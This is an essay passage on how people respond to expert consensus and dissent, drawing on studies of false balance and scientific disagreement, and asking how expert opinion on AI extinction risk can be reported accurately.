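In *How people decide who is correct when groups of scientists disagree* (2024), 3,150 Americans judged real disputes about dark matter, sea level rise and marijuana. They received information about each side, such as whether it had the majority, whether other scientists had replicated its results, and who employed its scientists. The majority position, replication, the quality of the information and the scientists' experience influenced the participants most. The scientists' employer mattered less, but no side in those disputes had a stake comparable to an AI company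 chief executive's.

Neither study compared executives who warn against their own product with executives who praise it. Researchers who resign to speak out are harder to accuse of self-interest because they have given up a salary, although some go on to promote a book or a new organisation.

### What happens when experts disagree in public

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction usually draw rebuttals soon after they appear. Even when a large majority of experts agree, seeing a few dissenters can change what people think.

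#### Small minorities

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) told 1,000 Americans about different levels of scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Even modest dissent made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who had read nothing about the scientific debate.

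Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume near-unanimity by default, which is hard to reconcile with people's low estimates of agreement among climate scientists. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024), a guide to the climate consensus, gives the public's estimate as 67%, and the average in Orchinik and colleagues' survey was 78%. Perhaps people who read nothing about scientists didn't think about them, and any mention of dissent created doubt in those who read it. Under either explanation, a true consensus message can lower support if it reveals dissenters the audience hadn't considered.

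This is a problem for messages about expert opinion on AI because the dissenting minorities are large. Saying that 58% of researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome also implies that 42% do not. If the environmental result carries over to AI, the public might support action more when told nothing about experts than when told what the majority thinks. It may not carry over, since people who follow AI news already know that prominent scientists disagree.

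#### Balanced quotations

Journalists often quote one expert from each side. Critics call this "false balance" when nearly all experts agree, and the usual remedy is to also report how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that remedy is enough.

His first three experiments, with about 800 people in total, used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed and negative reviews, then estimated its overall score on a review website. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Those who read the excerpts were worse at telling widely praised films from those that divided the critics. The difference was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments, and 0.59 in the third, where participants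 had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

In the third experiment, participants also rated how much the critics agreed in general. Those who had read the two opposing reviews perceived less agreement than those who saw only the counts, by more than one standard deviation. Another group, who read two typical reviews, perceived more agreement than those who saw only the counts. A reporter who chooses typical experts can therefore also mislead readers, by hiding how much the field disagrees.

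Koehler then showed each of 402 people the opinions of a panel of leading economists on one of four statements. The economists were divided on two of the statements and largely agreed on the other two. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. All participants saw the exact percentages, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side.

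The two comments greatly reduced perceived agreement on the statements that most economists supported, and made people less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. They had little effect where the economists were already divided. Whether people saw the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

One explanation is that people give too much weight to an example even when they know someone chose it for being unusual. In an earlier experiment that Koehler cites, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard formed a worse opinion of prison guards in general, even though they knew the guard was not typical.

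Giving figures for expert agreement may still reduce the distortion without removing it. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes later research in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus made people give less weight to climate change deniers.

A televised debate about AI should therefore reduce perceived consensus most on points where most researchers agree, such as whether catastrophic risks deserve researchers' attention, and less on whether the risk exceeds 10%, where researchers are divided. But it could also mislead viewers in a way Koehler didn't study. If a producer invites one scientist who puts the risk at 99% and another who puts it below 1%, viewers may place the typical researcher near 50%, although researchers' median estimates were 5% or 10%.

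#### How people explain disputes

People who see experts disagree also have to decide why. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) asked Americans about 56 forecasts in seven fields. People with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were the most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect financial or ideological bias. The most educated and cognitively able tended to think the subject was too complex or random for experts to agree. These results are especially relevant to extinction risk because estimates of it are also forecasts.

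*Lay Americans' views of why scientists disagree with each other* (2017) found that 453 people rated differences in competence and research methods as the most likely cause of scientific disputes, and interests and values as the least likely. On average, they thought every suggested cause was likely.

How people explain expert disagreement also depends on the topic. When Dieckmann and Johnson asked 605 Americans about three disputes, interests and values scored 3.34 out of 5 as a cause of disagreement about climate change, but 3.09 for dark matter, in which few people have a financial stake. In a second survey, about dietary salt and nanotechnology, people with less trust in science were more likely to blame interests and values. The public has a low opinion of AI scientists' impartiality, and there is a great deal of money in AI, so many people will probably attribute disputes about AI to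 interests.

People's explanation for why experts disagree could determine how the dispute affects their concern about AI extinction risk. People who think both sides are protecting their funding may ignore both. Those who think the question is too hard for anyone to settle may see the disagreement as a reason for caution, because nobody can assure them that the risk is small.

#### What researchers have tested on AI

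None of these experiments tested a dispute about extinction risk from AI. The closest is Koehler's statement that automation is a central reason for stagnant wages. Economists were divided on that statement, and the opposing comments should have made little difference there.

Direct evidence is sparse. In YouGov's 2023 poll, citing critics of the proposed pause alongside its supporters barely changed support for it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, estimates of the risk rose even though Greg Kestin put counterarguments to Nate Soares on stage. Audience members also became more confident in their answers, and 96% of those who responded afterwards thought the risk should be a global priority. But Kestin was passing on objections from colleagues, which is milder than having a second expert tell the audience that Soares is wrong. The study also had no control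 group, so it can't show how much the objections limited the rise in risk estimates.

### The argument for telling people what experts think

Even an effective message about expert opinion might mislead people. The case for sending one on AI risk has three premises:

1. People rely on experts to judge risks they can't assess themselves.
2. They are mistaken about what AI experts think.
3. Correcting a mistake of this kind does them a service.

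The first premise is partly a claim about how people should reason. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that laypeople are badly placed to settle disputes between experts, partly because they overestimate how well they understand the subject. That is a good reason for them to accept expert agreement where it exists. When experts disagree, a layperson can still defer to the field as a whole by accepting that the typical estimate is 5% or 10% and that nobody knows the true figure.

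The first premise only partly describes what people do. The majority position was one of the strongest influences on the Americans who judged scientific disputes. But messages about the climate consensus change people's own beliefs only about a fifth as much as they change their perception of that consensus.

The second premise is unproven, because hardly anyone has measured what the public thinks AI experts believe. A campaign with the message "experts are more worried than you think" is based on a guess about its audience, some of whom may already overestimate how worried experts are.

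If correcting mistakes is a service, as the third premise holds, it is a service whichever way the correction goes, which campaigners may not like. Someone who believes that most AI researchers expect extinction deserves to hear the 5% figure, even if she then stops worrying. A campaigner who would publish only the figures that increase concern is giving people an inaccurate view of the field, even if each figure is accurate.

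Selection can also happen more subtly, through the choice of question. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to name the three areas of AI risk that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, and 21.6% chose dangerous AI capabilities, slightly fewer than chose disinformation. Someone could honestly cite such a survey as evidence of broad expert concern about AI, but not as evidence that experts agree about extinction.

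#### The objection that there is no settled field

Critics can object that consensus messages about AI risk rely on the credibility of climate science, and that AI risk has no comparable field of experts. The *Consensus Handbook* compares groups of scientists, from economic geologists to researchers who publish on climate, and shows that groups with more expertise in climate research agree more widely that people are causing global warming. This makes it fairly clear whose opinion should count.

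With AI, the answer depends on which expertise matters. Superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction than specialists in existential risk did. The specialists know the arguments better, but people who already feared extinction were more likely to become specialists, so their higher estimates are not clear evidence that knowledge leads to concern. The superforecasters have better forecasting records on questions that resolve within a few years, but that skill may not help with predicting a catastrophe that has never happened. Field adds that online debate about the risk has begun to turn "tribal", so even well-informed people may be repeating their side's position.

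The handbook also warns against "fake experts", people without relevant expertise whom campaigners present as authorities to cast doubt on a consensus. The same tactic can exaggerate agreement, for example when a list of worried "AI experts" includes politicians and climate writers, even if every signature is genuine.

#### The reply that a modest claim can be accurate

The best reply is that someone can accurately report what a field agrees on even if it disagrees about other things. A pollster can ask a defined group whether they agree with one precisely worded statement and publish the result. If most AI researchers think that catastrophic risks deserve attention, a poll can report that accurately whether or not anyone can calculate the chance of extinction.

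Survey questions need careful wording even where the science is settled. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a survey of scientists on whether a virus causes COVID-19. Agreement in Argentina was oddly low, at 78%. The researchers suspected the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" and the invitation, which came from a philosopher and might have made scientists think about the nature of certainty. They emailed 577 Argentine scientists a new version, which said that "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes the disease. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed. If the wording and the sender's profession can lower measured agreement about a virus by 20 points, any figure for expert agreement about AI should be reported with the exact question asked.

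A modest claim can also mislead by what it implies. "Most AI researchers think catastrophic risks deserve concern" doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe is, but a reader may assume that nobody would bother to report it unless the researchers thought disaster likely. A writer who knows this and leaves out the probability is taking advantage of the misunderstanding.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* acknowledges that there is no obvious best way to present a view when a significant proportion of experts hold the minority position. With AI, at least, writers can report the size of both the majority and the minority.

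### Three ways to report expert opinion

These three sentences could all appear in a news report about extinction risk.

| Sentence | What it claims | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "AI experts agree that AI could cause human extinction." | The field as a whole accepts that extinction is possible | Which experts, how many, and how likely they think it is |
| "More than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." | A known group of people endorsed a priority | What share of the field agrees, and how likely the signers think extinction is |
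| "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5%." | The middle estimate in a defined group | How far researchers disagree, and that only 15% of those invited took part |

The first sentence is the most misleading, although every word can be defended. "Could" covers a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. "Agree" suggests something like the 97% consensus among climate scientists, and no survey has found that much agreement on AI extinction risk.

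The second is accurate, and readers can look up the names. It also suggests a good way to measure the consensus gap. Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the full statement within days of its release. If a pollster asked a random sample of AI researchers about the same wording, and asked the public to guess the result, the actual and guessed levels of agreement would refer to the same statement and the same group.

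The third sentence is the most informative and the least quotable. Adding "though more than a third put it at 10% or higher" would improve it by showing that the researchers disagree. It is also the most likely to reassure people, because many Americans start with an estimate above 5%.

Before publishing a sentence about expert opinion on AI extinction risk, a newspaper could show it to a few hundred people and ask them what chance of extinction a typical AI researcher would give. If most answered 50%, the sentence would have misinformed them.
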